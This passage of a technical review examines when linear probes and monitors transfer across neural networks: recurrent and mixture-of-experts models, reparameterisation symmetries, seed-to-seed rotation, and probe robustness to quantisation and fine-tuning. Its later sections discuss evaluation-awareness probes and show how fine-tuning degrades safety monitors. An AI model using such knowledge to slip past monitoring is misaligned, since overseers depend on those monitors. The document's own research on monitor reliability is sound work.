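Paulo and colleagues attached their truth probes to the residual stream. Probes that read the recurrent state instead must be much larger. In the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model that Yarden and colleagues studied, each layer's state contains 128 × 64 × 128 = 1,048,576 numbers, 256 times as many as a token's residual-stream vector.

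Yarden and colleagues gave the model a person's name, followed by a list of people and their professions, and trained probes to read the named person's profession from the model's state. With 20 possible professions, each probe had about 21 million weights. The training data was up to 64 states from each of 12,000 prompts, or at most 768,000 examples. Because states from the same prompt resemble each other, the researchers kept them together in either the training set or the test set. They trained the probes while the model was running so they didn't have to store the states on disk.

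The probes read the profession more accurately, and from earlier layers, when the word "target" appeared before the relevant entry. To find out why, the researchers switched to a list of phone numbers and trained smaller probes to detect whether a token belonged to the requested entry. One set read the token's vector of 4,096 numbers, and another read the layer's 128 gate values. With the extra word, the vector probes could identify the right entry within one or two layers. Without it, the probes took nearly ten layers to reach their best performance, and the gate probes lagged several layers behind the vector probes.

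The information couldn't have become linearly decodable from the gates before it was linearly decodable from the token's vector x. Before a final non-linear step, the gates are a linear function Gx, so a linear probe on them computes w · Gx = (Gᵀw) · x, which is also a linear probe on x. Anything linearly decodable from the gates at that point is therefore linearly decodable from x. The gates do affect the model's answers, though. Copying the gate values for the ten digits of the phone number from a run with the extra word raised accuracy almost to the level of that run.

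A smaller study was much less successful at reading the state. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) shortened Mamba-130M's state by averaging groups of 16 numbers, then trained a probe on the result to judge whether sentences were grammatically acceptable. The probe labelled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable, including the 322 that weren't. Predictions from probes on the layer's outputs had a correlation of about 0.25 with the correct labels.

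Wagh and Singh attribute the failure to the states being almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. But in a single run on film-review sentiment, a probe on the same kind of averaged state was 79% accurate, so the states contained usable differences. Preparing the data differently might have made these differences easier to find. Wagh and Singh normalised each vector separately, which keeps a pattern shared by all the vectors. Yarden and colleagues removed such a pattern by subtracting each coordinate's average over many states, and they didn't shorten the state. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them which choice mattered most.

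The probe's position in the sequence also matters. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) notes that Mamba loses information over long contexts, so a probe may find a fact soon after the model reads it but not a thousand tokens later.

### States that store values under keys

Some newer recurrent layers use a matrix as a lookup table. *SPARE* (2026) gives the update for one of these designs, Gated DeltaNet, as

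S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − α_t S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ, with output S_t q_t.

The layer stores a value v_t under a key k_t and later retrieves it with a query q_t. If the key has length 1 and β_t is 1, a query equal to the key returns exactly v_t.

Storing values under keys makes the state harder to probe. Suppose the state holds a single value v under the key k, so S = vkᵀ, and a researcher has fitted a probe to examples stored under the key k₀. If the probe's weights form the matrix uk₀ᵀ, its score is (u · v)(k₀ · k). The score is zero for any value stored under a key perpendicular to k₀, even if the probe should detect that value. The researcher therefore needs to fit the probe to examples with varied keys or read the state with suitable queries.

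*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) adapted sparse autoencoders to such states by giving each feature the same shape as a single update. A feature then needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384 and can replace one of the model's own updates. Replacing an update with a feature disturbed the output less than deleting the update at 92.4% of the tested positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 88.1% in a small Mamba-2 model.

Young says his work is, to his knowledge, the first reported steering intervention on the memory of such layers, but Paulo and colleagues had already steered recurrent states in 2024. Young's method is more precise because it edits individual writes. His results also show that a procedure may need more than refitting, since the same procedure did no better than chance in a replacement test on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

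### Replacing attention heads in Mamba

Transformer researchers often look for attention heads with a particular function and then change their outputs. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, had to construct a substitute for Mamba. They used its parameters to calculate how strongly each token influences each later token, which gives a matrix resembling an attention map. They averaged this matrix to get a weight w_t for each token and combined the hidden states into one vector,

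Σ_t w_t h_t.

In Mamba-130M this vector has 768 coordinates, which the paper appears to treat as separate "subspaces". The researchers found 668 whose values varied strongly across texts, then set each to zero and measured the effect on next-token predictions. They multiplied the 435 most important by 5 and another 155 by 2, but only at layer 20, where a separate analysis of the parameters suggested a bottleneck.

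Steering improved results by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. The researchers repeated the search for each model. Two of the seven were modified versions of Mamba, so the test is less broad than the number of models suggests.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It reports an average gain of 23.32% for Mamba but gives the largest gain as 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. Its detailed results for IFEval show 72.5% accuracy both with and without steering. Steering neighbouring layers reduced accuracy to 59–69%, so on this benchmark the evidence shows only that layer 20 was the least harmful choice.

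### Hybrid models

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers, which can have different functions. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) reports that disabling attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba reduced their accuracy at retrieving a fact from the prompt to 0%. Keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval.

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) found a similar but less absolute division in a hybrid made from a transformer. Retrieval dropped severely when the researchers removed any one of 11 of the 20 attention heads, but only 5 of the 492 state-space heads had the same effect. This concentration is partly by design, because the researchers had kept those 20 attention heads for their role in retrieval. A probe on a hybrid's residual stream can read information from both kinds of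 layer, but a researcher who wants to change retrieval needs to know which kind performs it.

### Probing routers and experts

A probe on the residual stream works the same way in a mixture-of-experts model as in any other transformer. GPT-OSS-20B has a residual stream, so the lack of a place to attach the probe doesn't explain why one transferred from another model failed.

A probe can also be trained on the router's scores. These are a linear function of the token's vector, so, as with Mamba's gates, a linear probe can't find anything in them that it couldn't find in the vector. The scores are still useful for studying what influences the choice of experts. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compared pairs of sentences that used a word in the same sense or in different senses. In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, the number of experts the sentences shared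 depended on whether the senses matched, and this effect grew in the middle layers.

Probing an expert requires a dataset limited to the tokens that the router sends to it. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) collected 5,000 tokens for each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, and kept only those routed to the expert under study. They trained logistic regressions on 1 to 64 of the expert's neurons and repeated the procedure on ordinary transformers, whose feed-forward layers process every token. Across 12 models, single neurons in experts generally identified concepts better than single neurons in the ordinary models.

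The comparison probably favours the experts. Herbst and colleagues used the best result from any layer and any expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 × 128 = 6,144 experts, while an ordinary transformer has one feed-forward network per layer. If the router divided tokens evenly, each expert would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, leaving fewer than 80 for testing. With so few test tokens, some experts could score well by chance.

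A fitted probe of this kind refers to particular neurons in a particular expert. For instance, Herbst and colleagues found that expert 57 in one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B responds to chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine". A probe fitted to that expert can't be used on an ordinary transformer, which isn't divided into experts.

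## Why does a probe fail on another model with the same architecture?

If two models have the same architecture, their corresponding layers have the same width, so a probe fitted to one model will run on the other. But its scores are usually meaningless if the models were trained separately, because neither the architecture nor the task determines which coordinates a network uses. Two models can return the same outputs from different activations, like the toy networks that multiply by 2 and 3 in opposite orders. A change of parameters that leaves the input-output function unchanged is called a *reparameterisation*.

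### A network with two linear layers

The simplest case is a network with two linear layers, y = W₂W₁x, whose activations are h = W₁x. Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is then

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

the same as before for every x. But the activations have changed from h to Qh. A probe with weights w gave the old activations the score w·h. To get the same score from the new ones, it needs the weights Q⁻ᵀw, where Q⁻ᵀ is the transpose of Q⁻¹, because

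(Q⁻ᵀw)·(Qh) = wᵀQ⁻¹Qh = w·h.

Suppose Model A adds two numbers. Its first layer passes them on unchanged, so h = x, and its readout weights W₂ are (1, 1). Model B computes the same sum but rotates the activations by 90°, which turns (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). Its readout weights are (−1, 1). For the input (3, 2), the two models compare as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
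| Output | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Score of the probe (1, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| Score of the probe (0, 1) | 2 | 3 |

The probe (1, 0) detects whether x₁ is positive. It is always right in Model A, but in Model B it outputs −x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are unrelated, it does no better than guessing. If they follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a correlation of 0.9, it is right for only 14% of inputs. A transferred probe can therefore score far below chance, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that the second model represents the opposite of the property. The corrected probe, (0, 1), outputs 3 in Model B, as the original did in Model A.

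Someone who knows Q can correct the probe without any labelled data, but queries can't reveal Q.

For a rotation, Q⁻ᵀ equals Q, so the probe's weights rotate with the activations. Other changes can affect probes and steering vectors differently. In Model A, the probe that reads x₁ and the steering vector that raises it by 1 are both (1, 0). Suppose Model C has the activations (x₁ + x₂, x₂). The probe now needs the weights (1, −1), but the steering vector is still (1, 0) because x₁ affects only the first activation. In general, a steering vector v becomes Qv and a probe w becomes Q⁻ᵀw, so a correction that works for one can be wrong for the other.

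### Why the property is still decodable

Every linear probe on h has an exact counterpart on Qh. The property therefore stays linearly decodable after the reparameterisation, even though the original probe's weights no longer work. So a probe's failure on a second model is no evidence that the property is missing there. Refitting the probe may give the same accuracy as before, but that is no evidence that the original probe would have worked.

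Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a general way to describe this difference. The information that activations h provide about a label y depends on V, the set of predictors one is willing to use:

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h).

H_V(y) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach without the activations, and H_V(y | h) is the lowest with them. If V contains every linear classifier, an invertible linear change of the activations' coordinates affects neither value. But the same change can greatly increase the loss of a single fitted probe, because its weights are fixed.

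Refitting may not find the exact counterpart, because the fitting method can depend on the coordinates. A penalty on ‖w‖² treats rotated activations the same as the originals, since a rotation doesn't change the length of w, but it doesn't treat rescaled activations the same. If one unit's activations become a hundred times smaller, the probe needs a weight a hundred times larger to keep that unit's contribution the same, and the penalty on that weight grows 10,000 times. The refitted probe will probably make almost no use of that unit.

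Standardising each coordinate, as Tsatsos did, removes this problem but makes the fit depend on rotation. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the property depends on the second. Standardising gives each a standard deviation of 1. After a 45° rotation, each coordinate mixes the two and has a standard deviation of about 7.1, so standardising divides both by 7.1. The informative direction then has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the penalty for using it is about 50 times as large as it was before the rotation.

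*Whitening*, which also removes the correlations between coordinates, would make a penalised probe unaffected by either kind of change. But it needs more examples than coordinates, and Tsatsos had far fewer. A difference-of-means probe also depends on the choice of coordinates. Refitted after the change, it scores an input as (Qδ)·(Qh), where δ is the original difference of means. This equals δ·h for every input only if Q is a rotation or a reflection.

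### Which changes a real network allows

In a linear network, Q can be any invertible matrix. Most hidden layers apply a non-linear function σ to each number separately, which rules out most choices of Q. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey, Brown and colleagues worked out which ones remain. They looked for matrices A such that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for some matrix B and every z, because the next layer can then undo the change by multiplying by B⁻¹.

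| Where the probe attaches | Changes that leave the outputs the same |
|---|---|
| Linear hidden layer | Any invertible matrix |
| Sigmoid hidden layer | Swapping units |
| ReLU hidden layer | Swapping units and multiplying each by a positive number |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations and reflections |

Swapping units 17 and 305 means exchanging two rows of the layer's weights, the matching biases, and two columns of the next layer's weights. The network's outputs stay the same, but a probe's seventeenth weight now multiplies what used to be activation 305. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the outputs unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z).

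Rotation doesn't work for units with a ReLU, because applying ReLU to the rotated values can destroy information. Suppose two units receive (−1, 1) for one input and (−1, 2) for another. ReLU turns these into (0, 1) and (0, 2), so later layers can distinguish the inputs. Rotating the values by 90° first gives (−1, −1) and (−2, −1). ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so later layers can no longer distinguish the inputs.

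Godfrey and colleagues confirmed this on a small image classifier. They changed the coordinates of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when they swapped and rescaled channels than when they applied a random rotation. The individual units of a ReLU layer are therefore special compared with arbitrary mixtures of them. Individual units were also easier to interpret than mixtures in a ResNet-50 classifier, but not in a modified version without the ReLU at the end of each residual block.

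A transformer's residual stream has no such function acting directly on its coordinates. Each block first normalises the stream, often with *RMSNorm*, which rescales the vector to a fixed length. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so normalising a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating a normalised one. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that rotating the residual stream leaves the model's outputs unchanged if the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream apply the rotation, and every matrix that reads from it undoes the rotation. *ARO* (2026) points out that an exact match requires the same rotation in the embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix.

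A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters (4,096 × 4,095 / 2). If the rotation is random, the cosine similarity between a probe's old weights and the correct new ones is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the old probe measures an almost unrelated direction.

Normalisation also rules out some changes. Doubling only the first coordinate of (3, 4) raises the vector's length from 5 to 7.2. Normalising to length 1 then makes the second coordinate 0.55 instead of 0.8, so the next block receives the wrong value.

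Many models also multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned gain. These gains would interfere with a rotation, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the next block's input weights can absorb them first. *LayerNorm*, an older alternative to RMSNorm, is a greater obstacle because it subtracts the average of the coordinates. It turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), but rotating (3, 1) by 90°, applying LayerNorm and rotating back gives (1, 1). Ashkboos and colleagues get around this by moving the subtraction into the preceding matrices, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm. Without that conversion, the only safe rotations are those that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed or reverse it.

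The changes that can break a probe therefore depend on where it attaches, even within one block. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) rotates a transformer's residual stream to protect users' data but only reorders the units inside its feed-forward layers, because those layers apply a function to each unit's value separately.

Such changes can also make a copy of a model look as if it had been trained separately. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), which develops tests for whether two models came from separate training runs, proves that rotating a language model leaves its outputs unchanged and notes that the change generally goes undetected. However, one of the paper's tests still works on rotated models.

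Developers sometimes have practical reasons to rotate a model. SliceGPT rotates the activations so that their coordinates line up with the directions in which they vary most, then deletes the coordinates that vary least. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks. A developer who did this would have to convert or refit every probe on the model. Accounting for the rotation would be easy, because the developer knows which rotation was applied.

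### How much the task determines the activations

The symmetries above show that activations can vary without affecting the outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) examines how much freedom remains once a network must solve a particular task. It derives formulas for every set of weights that minimises the training error of a two-layer linear network, and divides these solutions into classes. In the table, X contains the training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

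| Class of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | What stays free in the activations for the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost everything |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost everything |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Rotations and reflections |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Rotations and reflections |

A least-squares solution determines what the network does with input directions that never occur in training, but it doesn't further constrain the activations for the training data. To illustrate this, Braun and colleagues took a task about a hierarchy of items and chose a solution in which the items' activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The network still solved the task perfectly.

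In the two minimum-norm classes, the task fixes the dot product between the activations for any two training inputs, so the activations of any two solutions in the same class match after a single rotation or reflection. But a probe trained on one solution still needs that correction to work on another. When Braun and colleagues moved a network's weights along a random path through its solutions, a linear decoder fitted at the start quickly became inaccurate, although the network's outputs never changed.

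They then asked whether resistance to noise would favour some of these solutions. If the noise is in the inputs and has variance σ², the expected loss is

(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² + a constant.

Only the product W₂W₁ appears here. Since Q cancels in that product, every reparameterisation is equally robust to input noise, and such noise gives training no reason to prefer one set of activations. If the noise is in the parameters instead, and its variance suits the size of each layer, the expected loss is

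(1/2P)(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant),

where P is the number of training examples. Noise in W₂ multiplies the activations, so large activations make it worse. Noise in W₁ passes through W₂, so large readout weights make it worse. The best solution balances the two, which is what the minimum-representation-norm class does.

Networks that multiply a number by 6 in two steps show the difference. The table uses an input of 1 and leaves out the constants and scale factors.

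| First weight, second weight | Activation | Input-noise term | Parameter-noise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1 | 6 | 36 | 37 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 36 | 13 |
| √6, √6 | 2.45 | 36 | 12 |
| −√6, −√6 | −2.45 | 36 | 12 |

Input noise affects all four networks equally. The last two are more robust to parameter noise than the others, and equally so, but they have opposite activations. A probe that works on one of them by checking for a positive activation would give the wrong answer for every input on the other. Robustness to parameter noise limits the scale of the activations but doesn't determine their direction.

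In the linear networks, even solutions that reach the lowest possible error on a second dataset can have almost arbitrary activations.

The formulas cover only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same, though the network's confidence could change. In a stricter experiment, they rescaled units, duplicated them or added unused ones without changing the outputs at all. When they added noise to the parameters, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. Networks with duplicated units lost less than the others because the noise partly averaged out.

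These results give some reason to expect that separately trained networks differ mainly by a rotation, if training favours small weights and activations. Braun and colleagues consider this plausible, but their analysis leaves out how training reaches a solution.

### Independently trained language models

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether a rotation is enough for real language models, using nine versions of Pythia-70m. These have the same architecture and training data but started from different random weights, or *seeds*. Each has six layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers.

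McCann transferred sparse autoencoders instead of probes and measured how well they reconstructed the activations from their features. Each feature in the encoder is a weighted sum of the activations followed by a ReLU, so it works much like a linear probe. The measure was *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation.

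To align two models, McCann ran the same text through both and recorded the activations of the first model as the rows of a matrix A₀ and those of the other as the rows of A_N. The method, *orthogonal Procrustes alignment*, centres both matrices and finds the rotation or reflection that brings them closest together:

R = argmin over orthogonal O of ‖A_N O − A₀‖.

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of A_NᵀA₀. Alignment requires running both models on the same inputs, but those inputs don't need labels. A probe w for the first model becomes Rw on the second, with an adjusted offset if the models' average activations differ. For Models A and B above, with enough inputs, the formula gives exactly the 90° rotation and turns the probe (1, 0) into (0, 1).

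An autoencoder trained on one Pythia seed failed on the others without alignment. Its average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across seven points in the residual stream, and was negative from the third layer onwards. Applying one fitted rotation at each point raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. McCann found the same pattern in five small transformers trained to check sequences of brackets. When these models shared no weights, rotation raised explained variance from between −1.53 and −0.58 to between 0.965 and 0.987.

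The fitted rotations had an average distance from the identity matrix of 31.99, almost exactly the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation. McCann concludes that separately trained models use bases that differ by a random rotation. The rotation between an early checkpoint and the final one in a single Pythia run had a distance of only 16.8. Further training, including fine-tuning, may therefore disturb a probe less than training a new model does.

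The explained variances overstate the evidence for the central claim. In the bracket models, an autoencoder could also reconstruct random noise that had the same mean and covariance as the activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation could therefore score highly by lining up only the directions of greatest variance, without matching individual features. A more direct test is whether the same features respond to the same text. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between a feature's responses in two seeds was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 afterwards. The rotation helped, but most features still behaved quite differently in the two seeds.

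The rotations may also look more random than they are. Distance from the identity counts all 512 directions equally, but some hardly vary, and the fit in those depends largely on noise. An exact reparameterisation would also use one rotation throughout the model, whereas McCann fitted a new one at each point. When McCann searched for a single rotation to align the weights of the bracket models, along with reorderings and rescalings of the other parts, the mean squared error in the worst-matched matrix was still 0.26 to 0.30, compared with a target of 0.001.

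The directions that the autoencoders use to write their reconstructions matched across Pythia seeds, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with random rotations. If the models' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 features would typically have a similarity of only about 0.16. McCann attributes the autoencoders' failure to their encoders, which read from a rotated basis, but this doesn't explain why the output directions agree. They may agree because the autoencoders started training from the same random weights.

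In the paper's summary, McCann also says that a fitted rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but the reported experiments applied the vectors without rotating them. Vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the output of other Pythia seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as that of the original. McCann describes these effects as inverted, but they were measured with KL divergence, which gives only the size of a change in the output probabilities and so can't show that the vectors had the opposite effect. In the bracket models that used the same weights for input and output, one vector transferred cleanly, probably because the shared weights fixed its direction.

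McCann is an independent researcher working alone, and the largest models in the study have about 71 million parameters. The experiments are good evidence that a tool fitted to the activations of a model trained from one seed can fail completely on a model trained from another, and that an alignment that takes little compute restores much of the lost performance, but much weaker evidence that the models differ only by a rotation.

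### Differences a rotation can't capture

A rotation preserves the lengths of activation vectors and the angles between them, so it can't correct for stretching. Other invertible matrices can, but even these may not be enough. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another that had started from a different seed. Reordering and rescaling units at the join kept the loss of accuracy below about 10% at most of the layers, but a full linear map did noticeably better, so the two networks weren't just reordered and rescaled copies of each other.

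One model may also contain information that the other has discarded. Almudévar and Ortega point out that two models can perform a task equally well while ignoring different details that don't affect it. In the networks that Braun and colleagues studied, least-squares solutions often keep irrelevant parts of the input, while minimum-norm solutions drop them. If a network doesn't represent a detail, no linear map can restore it, so a probe for that detail fails even after being refitted to that network.

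*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such differences arise in networks with one non-linear hidden layer. It proves that the known symmetries of these networks change the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. A network can gain a feature without changing its outputs if the new unit's outgoing weight is zero, as it was for the unit that stored an applicant's sex in the loan-scoring network.

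In wide networks these additions can dominate the comparison between models. Theiss and colleagues compare two networks by listing the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs and correlating the two lists. For ten sufficiently varied inputs, a ReLU network with 44 more units than its function needs can get a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with any reference, whatever the network computes. This result doesn't show what training usually produces. Choosing the smallest weights that compute the same function removes the unnecessary features and, under some further conditions, allows only one set of dot products. Every network related by these symmetries must also keep at least one unit for each feature its function needs, so a refitted probe is more likely to work for such a feature than for an incidental one.

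Two models can also store the same information in forms that no linear map connects. Suppose one model stores a property in a single activation that is either 1 or −1. Another model uses two such activations, and the property is present exactly when they are equal. A small non-linear network can read the property from the second model, but a linear probe can't.

Finally, the models may solve the task by different methods. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list first, and others count the numbers to find duplicates. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each of six designs, all at least 96% accurate, and tested whether one model's activations mapped linearly onto another model's as easily as onto those of its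 own variants. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the test can't tell the two models apart, pairs of sorting models averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged 0.01.

They found a similar division between language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the families. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different internal circuits for this task. Such pairs of models may differ in what they compute, as well as in the coordinates they use to represent it. A sorting model has to represent which number comes third in the sorted list, but a counting model may never compute it. A probe for that number would then fail on the counting model, however carefully a researcher aligned or refitted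 it.

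## Does a probe keep working after its model is updated?

A probe is easiest to reuse after an update, because the new model keeps the old architecture and starts from the old parameters. If a layer computed σ(Wx + c) before the update, it computes σ((W + ΔW)x + c′) afterwards. If ΔW is small compared with W, each of the probe's weights still multiplies roughly the same quantity as before. By comparison, rotating the layer at random would typically take a ΔW about 1.4 times as large as W.

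There is direct evidence that updated models keep most of their coordinates. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) joined the first layers of a language model to the remaining layers of a further-trained version, without converting the activations at the join. The combined models still produced fluent text. By contrast, Godfrey and colleagues converted the activations when they joined classifiers trained from different seeds.

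The direction a probe reads still shifts somewhat as a model is trained further. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probes that detect whether a model is being tested, fitted separately at several stages of training the OLMo models. The probe's direction turned by about 44° in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34° in the 32-billion-parameter model between the base stage, when the model has only learned to predict text, and the later stages. The later stages differed from each other by less than 4°, so nearly all the turning happened in the first stage after the base model, when developers train the model to imitate example answers.

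Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, call a probe *frozen* if researchers fit it once and apply it unchanged, and *refit* if they fit it again for each version of the model. They report that frozen and refit probes change differently in accuracy later in training. Whether a frozen probe keeps working also depends on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested two frozen designs that predict a model's success on benchmarks. One kept an AUC of about 0.75 from step 200,000 to the end of training, while the other's fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

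### How much a rotation costs

Tsatsos derives what a frozen probe would lose if an update only rotated the direction that separates two classes. Suppose the probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with the same spread σ, and their means are d′σ apart. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one then has a mean of d′σ and a spread of σ√2, so

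AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If each class forms a round cloud, rotating the clouds by an angle θ multiplies the distance between their means along the probe's direction by cos θ and leaves the spread unchanged. The probe keeps a share cos θ of the class separation d′. The table applies this to a model on which a refitted probe would have an AUC of 0.93.

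| Rotation | Share of the separation kept | AUC of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.93 |
| 17° | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 89°, typical of a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Even a 30° rotation lowers AUC by only 0.03. The last row shows separately trained models, whose coordinates can differ by something close to a random rotation.

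Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so how much a rotation lowers a probe's AUC depends on its direction as well as its angle. Suppose the means of two classes are 2 apart on the first coordinate, where each class has a standard deviation of 1, and a probe reads only that coordinate. Its AUC is 0.92. After a 30° rotation, the probe reads a mixture of the first and second coordinates. If the second has a standard deviation of 10, the mixture is mostly noise, and the AUC falls to 0.60. If the second has a standard deviation of 0.1, the rotation shrinks the signal and the noise by about the same proportion, and the AUC stays at 0.92.

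### Numerical precision and batch size

A model's activations can change even when its parameters don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The order can depend on the batch size, the number of prompts the server processes together.

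In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three language models to classify film reviews and detect spam, then tested them at other batch sizes and precisions. For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. Rounding errors were tiny compared with the distance between the classes.

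Probes that read the model's own output were less stable. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs. Most of these changes occurred where rounding had led the model to choose a different word, causing the rest of the text to differ. The verdict changed in 12.9% of those cases, but in only 0.15% of cases where the recorded tokens matched. The changes went in both directions about equally often and largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by only 0.31 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

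The float16 format failed because it can't store numbers above 65,504, so most of Gemma-3-4B's activations overflowed and became unusable. Khatri's two tasks were also fairly easy. A monitor for rare attacks, with more inputs close to its threshold, would probably be more sensitive to rounding.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Developers often change the parameters too. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory to run. *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning, keeps the weight matrix W fixed and learns an addition ΔW = BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. At a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. Developers can compute the addition separately or merge it into W. *QLoRA* trains such an addition on top of a quantised model.

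Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on twelve updates of this kind. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. They detected four properties: harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which Duan calls "refusal-compliance". Duan used six layers and five training subsamples for each probe, which gave 2,520 combinations, or cells, of model, update, property, layer and subsample. This total excludes three quantised versions that were unavailable for Gemma.

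| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

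Quantisation did almost no harm to the probes, while fine-tuning often did. Merging the LoRA addition BA into the weights W made no difference, as expected, since W + BA is the same matrix either way. Duan concludes that fine-tuning is riskier on a quantised model, but the comparison uses different sets of adapters. The LoRA figures average over three adapters, for general instructions, safety and privacy, while the only QLoRA adapter was for safety.

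Duan suggests that quantisation does little harm to probes because it preserves the input-output function, but the small size of the weight change ΔW probably matters more. Quantisation keeps ΔW small by rounding each weight to a nearby value. Preserving the function can't be the whole explanation, because rotating the residual stream preserves it exactly and still ruins a probe.

The property made as much difference as the update.

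| Property | Median AUC before | Median change | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-compliance (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |

These rates include quantisation, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of the privacy cells and at most 12% of the refusal cells lost 0.05 or more.

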